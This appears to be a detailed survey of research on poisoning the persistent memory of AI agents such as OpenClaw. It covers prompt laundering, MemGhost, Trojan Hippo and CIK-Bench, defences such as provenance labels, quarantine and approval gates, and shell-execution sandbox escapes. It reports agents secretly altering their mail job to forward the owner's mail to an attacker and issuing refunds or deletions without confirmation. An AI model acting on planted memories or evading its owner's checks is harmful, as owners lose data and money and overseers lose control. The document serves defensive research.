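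A-MEM returns session notes, which can contain much of the original text. Graphiti also stores the full session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but none of the facts it returned contained that text. Mem0 loses more of the text during storage, probably because a model extracts facts from each session and drops some of the rest.

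Letta's failures were concentrated in fewer runs than A-MEM's, perhaps because an instruction that reaches Letta's core memory comes back in every session. At least one later task went wrong in 16.67% of runs with Letta and 45.70% with A-MEM, although the share of affected tasks wasn't much lower with Letta.

### Stronger attacks, copies and crowded memories

For the optimised attacks, GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote the planted text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from a separate practice environment. The share of later tasks affected roughly doubled for A-MEM and tripled for Letta. Most of Letta's increase came at the action stage, where the model followed the retrieved text 64.06% of the time, up from 23.59%. Graphiti changed little because its search still returned the text in fewer than a third of later sessions.

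A test that covers only the first session can underestimate an optimised attack. With A-MEM, the original text succeeded in 25.27% of the sessions in which the assistant first read it, and the optimised text in only 19.35%. But the optimised text affected more than twice as many later tasks.

Yang and colleagues also tracked copies of the planted instruction. If the assistant retrieves the instruction and makes the $10 transfer, the record of that session goes into memory, and a later search may return it as a precedent. With the optimised attack on A-MEM, such copies appeared in about 63% of the sessions that retrieved any planted text. In 13% of those sessions, only copies appeared, so deleting the original entry wouldn't have helped. Dash and colleagues expect a similar problem with skills in Hermes. If a skill includes the attacker's step and runs without an error, the assistant treats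 the step as proven and may build later improvements around it.

A memory full of harmless material weakens the attack. Yang and colleagues loaded an average of 48 past conversations, about 500 messages, before the mixed-area runs. The share of later tasks affected fell from 8.24% to 4.66% for A-MEM, from 8.44% to 5.32% for Memora, and from 14.29% to zero for Letta. The old conversations competed with the planted text for space in the search results. For A-MEM, the search returned the planted text about half as often, but the model still followed it about 12% of the time when it was returned. The attack still affected at least one later task in 45% of the Memora runs.

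An assistant with a nearly empty memory is therefore probably the easiest to poison. When Yang and colleagues planted the optimised text halfway through the single-area runs, Letta's rate fell to 6.65%, but Mem0's rose slightly, to 25.00%. So a few weeks of ordinary use may protect one memory system a lot and another hardly at all.

### Prompt laundering

MemoryDojo doesn't include OpenClaw's own memory files, where the model often decides what to write. Patrick Walsh's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (August 2026) describes an attack on that decision. Walsh, who works for the security vendor IronCore Labs, ran the tests in early April.

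Walsh had OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4, summarise a test inbox every hour, and then sent it malicious emails using a long list of known tricks, including impersonating the owner and hiding a request in a poem. The direct attacks failed. The model described some messages as coordinated injection attempts. In other cases, it told the owner what the sender wanted and let the owner decide. Walsh credits both GPT-5.4's training and OpenClaw's spotlighting. The published demonstrations Walsh looked at either didn't name their model or used an older or open one.

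But content from the failed emails was appearing in the daily notes. One note listed archiving emails with attachments to the attacker's address as an unfinished task. Another recorded a "policy reminder" that business mail belonged there. The hourly summaries had flagged many of these emails as suspicious, but the notes omitted the warnings and the markers for untrusted text. In any later session that loaded the notes, the assistant would read the attacker's claims as its own notes. Walsh calls this prompt laundering, because the text loses the evidence of its origin as it moves into more trusted files.

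The notes alone weren't enough because the hourly email job didn't load them. It did load MEMORY.md, which, by Walsh's account, was included in every context at that time. Over several days, Walsh sent emails claiming that the attacker's address was another of the owner's accounts. OpenClaw also instructed the model not to message external recipients on its own during scheduled jobs, so Walsh sent more emails claiming that the address was internal. If the emails were spaced out, Walsh rarely needed more than four to establish a claim.

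After the third email about the "internal" address, the hourly job wrote the claim into that day's note, MEMORY.md and USER.md. Walsh had expected to wait for dreaming to move it into MEMORY.md. None of the emails had mentioned USER.md, and the owner had not approved any of the changes.

After that, Walsh could send instructions from the attacker's address without disguising them. The first attempts failed for technical reasons, so Walsh read the assistant's logs and sent more detailed instructions. Without telling the owner, the assistant then changed its own email job to forward new messages to the attacker and leave the attacker's emails out of the summaries. Cleaning the memory files would no longer have stopped the leak, because the altered job would have kept forwarding mail.

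### Why repetition helped

Walsh explains that assistants build memories from summaries of past sessions, and that a repeated statement is more likely to be included in a summary. Dash and colleagues tested this separately by repeating a claim, in the same or different words, in material that the assistant later compacted. The claim entered memory 45.10% of the time on OpenClaw and 85.17% on Hermes. They think the summarising model treats repetition as a sign of importance. Repetition also raises OpenClaw's dreaming score.

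Dreaming can't explain the last step of Walsh's attack, though, because the hourly job updated the trusted files first. MEMORY.md already contained other planted facts, such as the name of the owner's supposed boss, so the new claim was consistent with the information the model read about its owner. The emails also included emphatic instructions to remember the claim, and one included a complaint about having to repeat it. Walsh's test therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from repetition and how much from the wording.

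A false claim that an address belongs to the owner looks like any other fact, whereas a request to forward the inbox looks suspicious. The model can't check the claim, and only the owner knows it's false.

Walsh worked alone, tested one model with one inbox, and doesn't report a success rate. A real attacker couldn't have read the logs. The hourly summaries mentioned the incoming emails, so an attentive owner might have noticed the campaign. Walsh also played the owner, and felt no need to react because the assistant seemed to be handling the messages properly. Deleting the emails didn't remove the notes.

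Walsh thinks an assistant that reads everything but reports little would be an easier target, which is plausible but untested. OpenClaw's current documentation describes provenance checks that should partly block this route, but the April test can't show how well they work.

### A single email that the owner doesn't notice

Walsh needed several emails and could see how the assistant responded. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the attack harder by allowing only one email and no feedback. They count an attack as successful only if the assistant saves the false memory, doesn't reveal this in its visible reply, and behaves differently because of the memory in a later session. Earlier tests had usually measured only one of these steps.

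Their attack, MemGhost, uses a small language model to write such emails. The researchers trained the model by having it attack a stand-in assistant they built with similar memory files and mail tools. Another model scored each attempt by what the stand-in saved and how it replied to its user. An email that changed nothing in memory earned no reward. A change to a file that loads in every session counted five times as much as a change to a note the assistant would have to search for. After training, the small model could write an email for a new false memory in a single try.

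On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases when the assistant checked mail in the background, and in 75.0% when the user asked for a summary. Five handwritten methods scored 0% against the same model, which is consistent with the failure of Walsh's direct attacks. GPT-5.4 can therefore resist well-known tricks but still be vulnerable to an email written by a trained attacker.

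The same method worked on other assistants running GPT-5.4. In background checks, it succeeded 80.4% of the time on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. With Mem0 in place of OpenClaw's memory files, the rate was 85.7%. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, in an assistant built with Anthropic's software, the method succeeded 71.4% of the time in the background and 48.2% when the user asked.

The attack succeeds much less often when the assistant tells its owner what it is doing. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of the user-requested checks, but the full attack succeeded in only 21.4% because the model kept printing its reasoning in the chat. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, success fell from 75.0% to 1.8% when the user also asked the assistant to report what it had checked and done. In a background check, no user asks for a report, and the assistant's replies may never reach the chat.

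The 87.5% figure measures how often one email can plant a false memory that is already known to work on the model tested. Zhang and colleagues placed each of 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, kept the 108 that changed its behaviour, and drew the 56 test cases from those. The rate for false memories in general would be lower. The tests also assume that the email has got past any spam filter.

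### Rules hidden in documents

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (September 2026), Huang, Zhang and Jia studied documents that the user gives to the assistant. They took 30 ordinary quiz questions and added a request to remember a rule, such as inviting a certain address to every new calendar event. Four rules and three formats (plain text, PDF and image) produced 360 samples. The user asked only for the answer to the quiz question, then opened a new session and asked for a harmless task to which the rule applied, such as creating an event.

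On OpenClaw, the assistant saved the rule 73.7% of the time, and information leaked in 55.5% of the later-session trials. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the figures were 66.9% and 81.7%. These are averages over DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max. The two rates have different denominators, so the leak rate can be higher than the save rate and is not the share of all planted documents that led to a leak.

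OpenClaw saved the rule 99.4% of the time when it came from plain text, 67.2% when it came from a PDF, and 54.5% when it came from an image. Plain text can go straight into the user's task, while the assistant usually needs a tool to open a PDF or image. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant is more likely to treat content it opens with a tool as untrusted. So pasting a stranger's text into the chat may be riskier than letting the assistant open it as a file.

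The published results for OpenClaw vary widely:

| Study | Model | Saved to memory | Affected a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 34.3% of attempts | 17.4% of saved entries |
| Huang and colleagues | Two DeepSeek V4 models, Qwen3-Max | 73.7% of attempts | 55.5% of later-session trials |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Not comparable | 75.0% of saved rules |
| Zhang and colleagues, background checks | GPT-5.4 | 96.4% of attempts | 87.5% of attempts |

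Different models and attacks account for some of this, but the way saved text returns to the context probably matters too. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, the model had to search for the saved text. Wang and colleagues turned the search off and restored the memory files themselves, so a failed search couldn't keep the rule out of the context. Zhang and colleagues optimized their emails to get text into files that load in every session. Wang and colleagues also made saving easier by explicitly asking the assistant to adopt a working convention in the first task, so their insertion rate isn't comparable with the others.

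Wang and colleagues also checked whether anything looked wrong while the assistant followed a saved rule. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 55.71% of the cases with a saved rule, the assistant made the attacker's choice, completed the owner's task, and showed no odd behaviour such as looping or contradicting itself. An owner who checked only whether the task was finished would have missed these cases.

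### How long a planted instruction lasts

In the Trojan Hippo attack, an email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory that applies only when the user discusses a sensitive subject such as tax, health or a legal dispute. Months later, the user may mention their income while asking for help with a tax return, and the assistant then emails that message to the attacker. Security researchers had already shown individual attacks of this kind on ChatGPT and Gemini. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they work and whether they still work after a long period of ordinary use.

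Researchers built a simulated email assistant and gave it one malicious email, followed by 100 harmless sessions and then a sensitive question. An attack counted as successful only if all the personal details in the user's message reached the attacker. Attacks succeeded 80–100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. When the researchers reused the emails from the GPT-5-mini tests against the larger GPT-5 without adapting them, the success rate was 0–70%.

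These attackers had the advantage of knowing the assistant's instructions and memory design, and they used software to refine each email for up to 40 rounds before the final test. The results depended heavily on the order of the harmless sessions. Of the 20 orderings tried with one type of memory, 14 gave a success rate of 100% and the other six gave much lower rates. The experiment shows that a planted instruction can outlast 100 sessions, but Das and colleagues didn't test OpenClaw.

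Other studies found some decline much sooner. In tests on Claude Code, Wang and colleagues put four unrelated sessions between planting the rules and testing them. The share of saved rules that the assistant followed fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5, and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Huang and colleagues added up to five harmless tasks and reported no consistent decline, but after five tasks the rate was lower in all eight combinations of assistant and rule. On OpenClaw, the rate for the email rule fell from 36.7% to 10.0%, while the rate for the calendar rule fell only from 90.0% to 86.7%.

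Where the assistant stores the instruction may explain much of the disagreement. In MemoryDojo's mixed-area runs, the rate for Letta, whose core memory is always loaded, stayed at around 15% even when over 30 tasks had passed since planting, while the rates for the other four systems fell. An instruction that the assistant has to search for competes with newer notes, unlike one in a file that loads every time. But if the instruction mentions tax, a search by meaning is most likely to find it when the owner brings up tax.

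## What protects memory and what the protection costs

CIK-Bench, a benchmark from April 2026, tests both attacks and defences on one working copy of OpenClaw. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran the assistant on a Mac Mini and connected it to real accounts on Gmail and the payment service Stripe, which was in test mode so that no money moved. CIK stands for capability, identity and knowledge, the three kinds of stored state an attacker might change. Capability means the assistant's skills, identity means the files that set its persona and rules and describe its owner (SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, AGENTS.md and USER.md), and knowledge means the learned facts in MEMORY.md.

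### Attacks on a live assistant

Most of Wang and colleagues' tests used two sessions. In the first, they planted a false fact, a trusted address or a malicious skill. In the second, they sent a harmless-sounding request that the planted material made dangerous. In one case, they had the assistant note in MEMORY.md that its owner regularly refunds recent charges. When they asked for "the usual refund pass" in a new session, the assistant issued six refunds worth $867.97. Without the note, it asked for confirmation first.

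Six of the 12 scenarios leak private data, such as login credentials, a passport scan or medical notes. The other six involve actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling subscriptions, deleting mail permanently or ending a contract in the owner's name. The researchers tested each model on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and averaged the results over five runs. An attack succeeded only if the assistant took the harmful action without asking first.

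| Model | No poisoning | Altered identity files | Malicious skills | Planted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% | 55.4% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% | 57.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% | 71.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |

Poisoning raised the average attack success rate from 24.6% to 64.3% when it targeted identity files, 68.3% when it targeted skills, and 74.4% when it targeted facts. Opus 4.6 was the least vulnerable model, but even the lowest attack success rate against it after poisoning was more than three times the rate without poisoning.

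These figures probably overstate the danger from a stranger's email. The researchers planted facts and identity changes through ordinary chat messages, which the assistant treated as coming from its owner. It saved the planted facts 87.5–100% of the time and the identity changes 65.4–96.2% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the gap between poisoned and unpoisoned cases may also come from missing information rather than caution. An assistant with no backup address on file has to ask where to send a backup, and the benchmark counts that question as a successful defence.

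The results for skills depended on whether the harmful part was text or code. Harmful instructions in a skill's description worked on Sonnet 4.5 in 75.0% of cases and on Opus 4.6 in 3.3%. But when the harmful part was a script in the skill, Opus ran it every time, because most models run a skill's code without reading it.

### Warnings and a checklist

Wang and colleagues then tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest rates after poisoning. The first added facts about risk to MEMORY.md (for example, that refunds are irreversible), the second added safety principles to AGENTS.md, and the third added a skill called GuardianClaw with a checklist to go through before any consequential action.

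| Defence | No poisoning | Altered identity files | Malicious skills | Planted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Risk facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 36.2% | 76.9% | 35.8% |
| Principles in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Checklist, loaded at the start | 1.7% | 9.2% | 63.8% | 17.5% |
| Checklist, installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 71.7% |

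Using the checklist, the model checks whether the owner clearly asked for the action, whether it can be undone and whether it affects many items at once. A stored note about the owner's habits doesn't count as a clear request. The checklist works better than general warnings, probably because the model applies it to the specific action it is about to take. It does little against a malicious script, because the script's actions don't pass through the model as it runs. The owner has to make sure the checklist loads in every session, since the model didn't open it unprompted.

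The checklist also includes a warning about soft wording such as "the usual", the phrase in the refund request, so it may work better in these scenarios than in others. Because every question to the owner counted as a success, a checklist that led to a question every time would have scored perfectly. The study doesn't report how often this checklist would delay legitimate work.

### Why the model can't tell good updates from bad ones

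The last defence in CIK-Bench is meant to keep planted text out of the files. A paragraph in AGENTS.md tells the model to show the owner any change that could affect later sessions and to wait for approval before writing it. This rule cut the share of planted changes that got into the files from 87.0% to 5.0%. CIK-Bench also tested a matching set of legitimate updates, such as a refund policy or a contact's details. Without the rule, the assistant saved all of them. With it, Sonnet 4.5 saved 13.2%, Opus 4.6 saved 10.0%, and the other two models each saved less than 1%.

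Wang and colleagues call this a trade-off between evolution and safety, because the files that let the assistant learn are the same ones an attacker wants to change. The assistant mostly held the legitimate updates for approval, so the owner could still have let them in by answering. But the model clearly did not help separate legitimate updates from planted ones. Sonnet 4.5 let through 16.8% of the planted changes and a slightly smaller share of the legitimate ones.

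As in Walsh's test, a false memory entry can look exactly like a true one. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a note about a supplier's new account reads the same whether the supplier or a thief wrote it. The owner might check an entry about refund habits against past transactions, but has no outside record to check an entry about whom the owner trusts.

Dash and colleagues point out that filters for injected commands also miss such text. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content screen refused none of 360 false memories.

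Filters can also withhold good memories. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacker present, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One defence, which had the model judge each memory before use, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for withholding only two. Accuracy didn't measurably fall, and all four defences together used only 4.5% more tokens, the units of text by which companies usually charge for models. However, an owner may never learn which memories the filter withheld.

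### Labels that travel with the memory

If a memory's text can't show whether it is safe, a record of its source may help, but assistants often lose that record when they condense a conversation into notes. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as where the user lives, but in one the user states it and in the other it comes from a third party, a tool or the assistant itself.

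The pairs were run through seven ways of writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the assistant stored some of the other parties' claims as if the user had made or approved them. The remaining combination stored none of those claims at all. On average, assistants stored 17.8% of the claims this way, kept 8.2% with the source intact and left out the rest.

Zhan and colleagues then had a model find the message each memory came from, and ordinary code turned that message's role (user, assistant or tool) into a label stored next to the memory. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed at about 40%.

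Labels are also easy to lose by accident. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes memory software whose merging step silently dropped any source information that wasn't on a fixed list of fields. The developers now run an automatic test for this. Compaction is harder to fix, according to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), because there is no separate storage decision at which software could check the source. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes signing each entry and recording which earlier entries it came from. This adds less than a millisecond per operation, but the evaluation used scripted attacks without calling a real model.

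A label also does nothing unless the model or the software acts on it. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) examined OpenClaw's code as of 27 April 2026 and found that no later step in the software checked the markers OpenClaw put around outside text. Suppose an attacker's email recommends a "daily health check" that reports to the attacker's web address, and the assistant saves the tip. When the owner later asks for that health check, the assistant can schedule a job that reports to that address, and the software treats the job as the owner's own. OpenClaw's current provenance checks on memory files and dreaming do act on such labels.

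### Showing a label or enforcing it

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared labels that the model only sees with labels that the software enforces. Six models each worked as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions and encountered 150 planted items, such as a false payment account. In the enforced version, the software never merged trusted and untrusted entries, and it asked the user before an action could rely on an untrusted value. The last three columns come from runs without an attacker.

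| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, labels shown | Attacks, labels enforced | Done without asking, no defence | Done without asking, labels shown | Done without asking, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
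| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

A visible label made a clear difference for most of these models but almost none for Llama 4 Maverick. Since an owner can't easily predict how a new model will behave, enforcement is the safer choice. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a skilled attacker would probably succeed more often than the first two columns suggest.

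The 86% figure follows from the design of the test. Each run included 15 legitimate facts from outside, such as a supplier's real account, and the assistant had to check each one with the user once, which accounted for 15 of 105 requests, or 14%. The software then stored the fact as the user's own and didn't ask again. The number of questions therefore grows with the number of outside facts the assistant relies on, and an owner who pays the same few suppliers every month would soon see very few questions.

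The more cautious models asked the user more questions when the labels were only shown. When the user answered, the software merged the answer with untrusted notes on the same topic, which made the merged entry untrusted too. Of Gemini's 155 questions to the user, 80 were about something the user had already told it.

### Quarantine and expiry

Quarantine lets the assistant keep outside claims without acting on them. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds quarantine to OpenClaw by dividing memory into a policy zone that only the owner writes, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone, and by splitting the assistant into four roles. An observer reads outside material and files claims in the untrusted zone, but can't take outward actions. A planner and an executor do the owner's work without seeing the untrusted zone. A gatekeeper moves a claim into the trusted zone only if it is consistent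 with the policy or with what the trusted zone already contains.

Across four models, attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials on ordinary OpenClaw and in 6 of 480 with ZoneClaw. The assistant still completed the owner's task in 458 trials. One attack was meant to copy every outgoing email to an extra address, and another was meant to replace the owner's usual source of information. Planted claims often stayed in the untrusted zone but had no effect there.

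The gatekeeper is also a language model, so a persuasive claim could get past it. The zones depend on what each role is given to read and which tools it may use, and the operating system does not separate them. For the owner, the main drawback is probably that the assistant learns more slowly. For example, a supplier's new account number won't match anything in the trusted zone, so it may stay in quarantine until the owner or an approved source confirms it.

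An expiry date limits how long a planted entry stays in memory. In Motwani's tests, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, which would stop an instruction like Trojan Hippo's from lasting for 100. But expiry does not stop an attack that comes sooner, and it also deletes useful facts. With labels enforced and no attacker, 1–7% of requests needed a detail that the assistant had lost or never saved. Owners would notice this more with a fact they need once a year, such as an accountant's address, than with one they use every week.

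### Approval queues and read-only files

An approval queue holds each proposed memory until the owner decides whether to save it. It can stop a falsehood that only the owner would recognise, but it depends on the owner reading carefully. Motwani varied how often the simulated user approved a planted value. With Llama 4 Maverick, attacks never succeeded if the user rejected every planted value, but they succeeded 4.7% of the time if the user approved one bad request in ten, and 15.3% if the user approved half. Attacks on Sonnet 5.5, Gemini and Haiku never succeeded at any approval rate, because these models prompted the user for the right value and never proposed the planted one. An open question takes more effort to answer than a yes-or-no prompt, but it avoids the risk of a careless owner approving a false value.

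The simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real owner might look up the account number in the inbox and copy it from the attacker's email. Queued memory requests also add to the approval prompts for commands, and people who see too many requests stop reading them.

Making a file read-only is less disruptive. Owners rarely need to change AGENTS.md or SOUL.md, so locking those two would inconvenience them little and would stop the assistant from rewriting its own rules. The operating system has to enforce the lock, unlike the "file protection" in CIK-Bench, which was only a written request. Even then, an assistant with a shell under the owner's account can usually unlock the owner's files, so the files should belong to another account.

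Locking a rule doesn't stop text planted elsewhere from influencing the assistant. Ma and colleagues put a harmless writing habit into OpenClaw's memory, and the assistant followed it in 14 of 30 tasks. When memory also held a policy against unrequested additions, the assistant still followed the habit in four. Locking MEMORY.md as well would keep new planted facts out of it, but the assistant could no longer save lasting facts there by itself.

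### Undoing the damage

Version history helps after an attack succeeds. With the kind of backup OpenClaw recommends, the owner can compare versions, find the planted line and restore an earlier copy. Deng and colleagues propose automatic checkpoints for OpenClaw because some planted entries become apparent only when the assistant later uses them.

Restoring the files can't recall an email or reverse a payment. It also wouldn't have repaired the altered mail job in Walsh's prompt-laundering test. Restoring a month-old copy discards everything the assistant has learned since, and may bring back private details the owner has since deleted. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, therefore require any restoration to preserve later deletions.

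Removing only the bad entries is better, but the assistant may have used them to write others, like the copies that MemoryDojo tracked. Source records make these later entries easier to find. When Motwani withdrew the planted documents at the end of each run, 67–93% of the planted items that the undefended assistants had saved were still in memory, compared with none when labels were used.

But this kind of deletion can also remove a lot of good memory, especially when each summary covers a long stretch of conversation. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, which deletes everything derived from a deleted source. When the assistant had summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and its question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score fell only from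 31.8 to 30.7.

### Machine-checked rules

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs and Stony Brook University, describes a system that restricts what the main model can read. A separate reader model without tools searches the untrusted memory, and the main model receives only a reference to what the reader found. To see the content itself or pass it to a sensitive tool, the assistant needs approval at a gate, which displays the exact value, its source and the user's original request.

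The researchers proved two properties of this design. The first, action integrity, means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool. The second concerns the model's behaviour. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same trusted starting point, user input and random choices but different untrusted memories. Let DT be everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and let Beh be all the main model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

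DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Planted text can't change what the assistant does unless it also changes something at the gate. The proof-checking program Lean verified both results for a single user. They assume that the source labels are correct, that stored entries don't change, and that the gate displays values accurately.

The proofs don't show that an approved value is true. Approval also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, whatever the purpose, so an account number approved for one payment could be used in another.

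Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo with four models. When a language model made the decisions at the gate, no attack succeeded. Even with a gate that approved everything, only 0–10% of attacks succeeded. They didn't test attackers who rewrite their text to fool the model at the gate.

The defences' effect on ordinary tasks varied by model. Using a memory that searches past conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 99% on these tasks with no defence, but 20% of attacks succeeded. With PerMIT, it scored 89% if the gate always decided correctly and 83% if GPT-5.4 made the decisions itself. The strictest of the four defences that Das and colleagues had proposed lowered the score to 67%. Sonnet 4.6 did better with PerMIT than with no defence, perhaps because of the new reader.

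Users can also share approvals, so that once enough people have confirmed an entry, it needs no further checks. In a simulated community of 120 users, this saved each of them 2.36 approvals, or 38%. However, they then have to rely on other people's judgement.

### A true statement about someone else

The defences so far mostly check where a memory came from. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack from October 2026 in which the source is correct and the statement is true. The attacker's agent publishes a conversation with its user on a social network for agents, modelled on Moltbook. In the conversation, the user says they prefer a certain weather service. Another person's assistant reads the post and saves the preference as its owner's.

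Every post carried a label naming the agent that published it, and the label stayed attached while the assistant saved and retrieved memories. The label didn't prevent misattribution because it showed who published the post, not whom "user" referred to. When the researchers told three memory systems to record whose preference each entry was, Mem0 assigned 92.4% of the entries to its own user, and A-MEM and Hindsight assigned all of them to theirs. A model that screened the posts for attacks let them through because they contained no false claims or commands.

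Across five memory systems and six models, the assistant chose the attacker's tool 92.37% of the time on average. In a second version, the post also included a wish for more accurate results, and the attacker's tool was advertised as more accurate when given personal details. The assistant handed over the details 69.57% of the time. The rate was 18.15% for GPT-5.6 Luna with the memory system MemOS and 96.80% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with LangMem.

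The model misattributes preferences because the post quotes a conversation. When the post stated the preferences of the agent's owner without quoting a conversation, Mem0 attributed more than 90% of the stored entries correctly. When A-MEM or Hindsight retrieved a correctly attributed entry, the attack succeeded only about 9% of the time. Memory software could therefore do much better if it identified who holds each preference before shortening the text, and stored that person's name with the preference.

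Requiring an owner's approval before an outside post can become one of their preferences should also catch many of these cases, though Bu and colleagues didn't test such a rule. An owner would probably notice a preference for a weather service they had never heard of. But most owners will say yes if the assistant asks whether they prefer more accurate results.

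## Running code on the owner's machine

Suppose the plumber sends a scanned invoice and the owner asks the assistant to copy the amount into a spreadsheet. The model has no tool for reading scans, so it outputs a call to the shell tool, with a line of text that names a program and the file to open. The software around the model then determines whether and where to run that line.

### Who checks the command

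In OpenClaw, this depends mainly on one setting. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five values:

| Setting | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs only if it matches the owner's list |
| ask | It runs if it matches the list; otherwise OpenClaw asks the owner |
| auto | It runs if it matches the list; otherwise a reviewer model allows it once, refuses it or asks the owner |
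| full | It runs without a question |

By default, a new installation runs any command the model requests on the owner's machine, a setting called "full". OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", meant for a single trusted owner. The sandbox is also off by default, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, and TechSpot reported that version 2.0 left it off. OpenClaw advises owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage this could do, but in a default installation the owner still has to set those limits.

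### What the command can reach

The command runs under the same user account as the gateway, usually the owner's. Operating systems grant access by account, so the command can generally open the owner's documents, the browser profile that keeps the owner signed in to websites, and the key files used to log in to other computers. It can also contact any network address the computer can reach, including other devices in the home.

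In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research analysed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. They point out that the assistant can also change its own program and settings, so an injected instruction could make it switch off its security features one after another. They describe this risk as theoretical and don't report carrying out such an attack, but they argue that no patch can remove the risk because it follows from letting the assistant act as the user.

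Administrator rights increase the damage an attacker can do through a hijacked session. Some owners let their account run administrator commands without a password, which allows the assistant to install system updates. An attacker could use the same right to change the machine's passwords and keep control of it.

### Why the workspace folder is not a boundary

Commands start in the workspace, but the operating system lets them open any folder the account can access. The assistant's software could check the text of a command for outside locations, but some commands work out the location only as they run. A command can also open an outside file through a link, a small file in the workspace that points to a file elsewhere, in which case the command's text mentions only the workspace.

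*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to reach files outside the workspace: moving up through the folders, giving a full path, and using a link. On average, 17% of these attempts were blocked, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, stopped one of the three. The paper calls these attempts sandbox escapes, although the "sandbox" was a designated folder. In the tests without extra defences, the software logged access to outside files but didn't block it. Two of the three target files were a system log and a list of network names, which people open for ordinary reasons, so the models had little reason to refuse.

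A small test from October 2026 had a similar result. According to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), a machine-written summary of someone else's article, OpenClaw 2026.9.3 with the small model Qwen 3.5 4B read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, but refused one request to create a file there.

### Refusal by the model

In a default installation, the model's refusal is the only check on a command. The three workspace tests are among 47 scenarios that Shan and colleagues ran in March 2026 on OpenClaw's development version, with six models. Others included disguised commands, theft of login keys, tampering with trusted programs, and attempts to gain administrator rights. The researchers ran each scenario with and without an approval layer they had added to OpenClaw.

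| Model | Blocked without the layer | Blocked with the layer | Extra scenarios blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

The choice of model made far more difference than the layer. But in most scenarios the user typed the request, so these rates don't measure resistance to strangers. An owner might well make some of the requests, such as showing the current username or listing the running services. The study didn't measure how often the models refused legitimate work, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

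Only one scenario had its instructions hidden in a file that the user wanted summarised. Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused to follow those instructions, with or without the layer. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed them in both cases.

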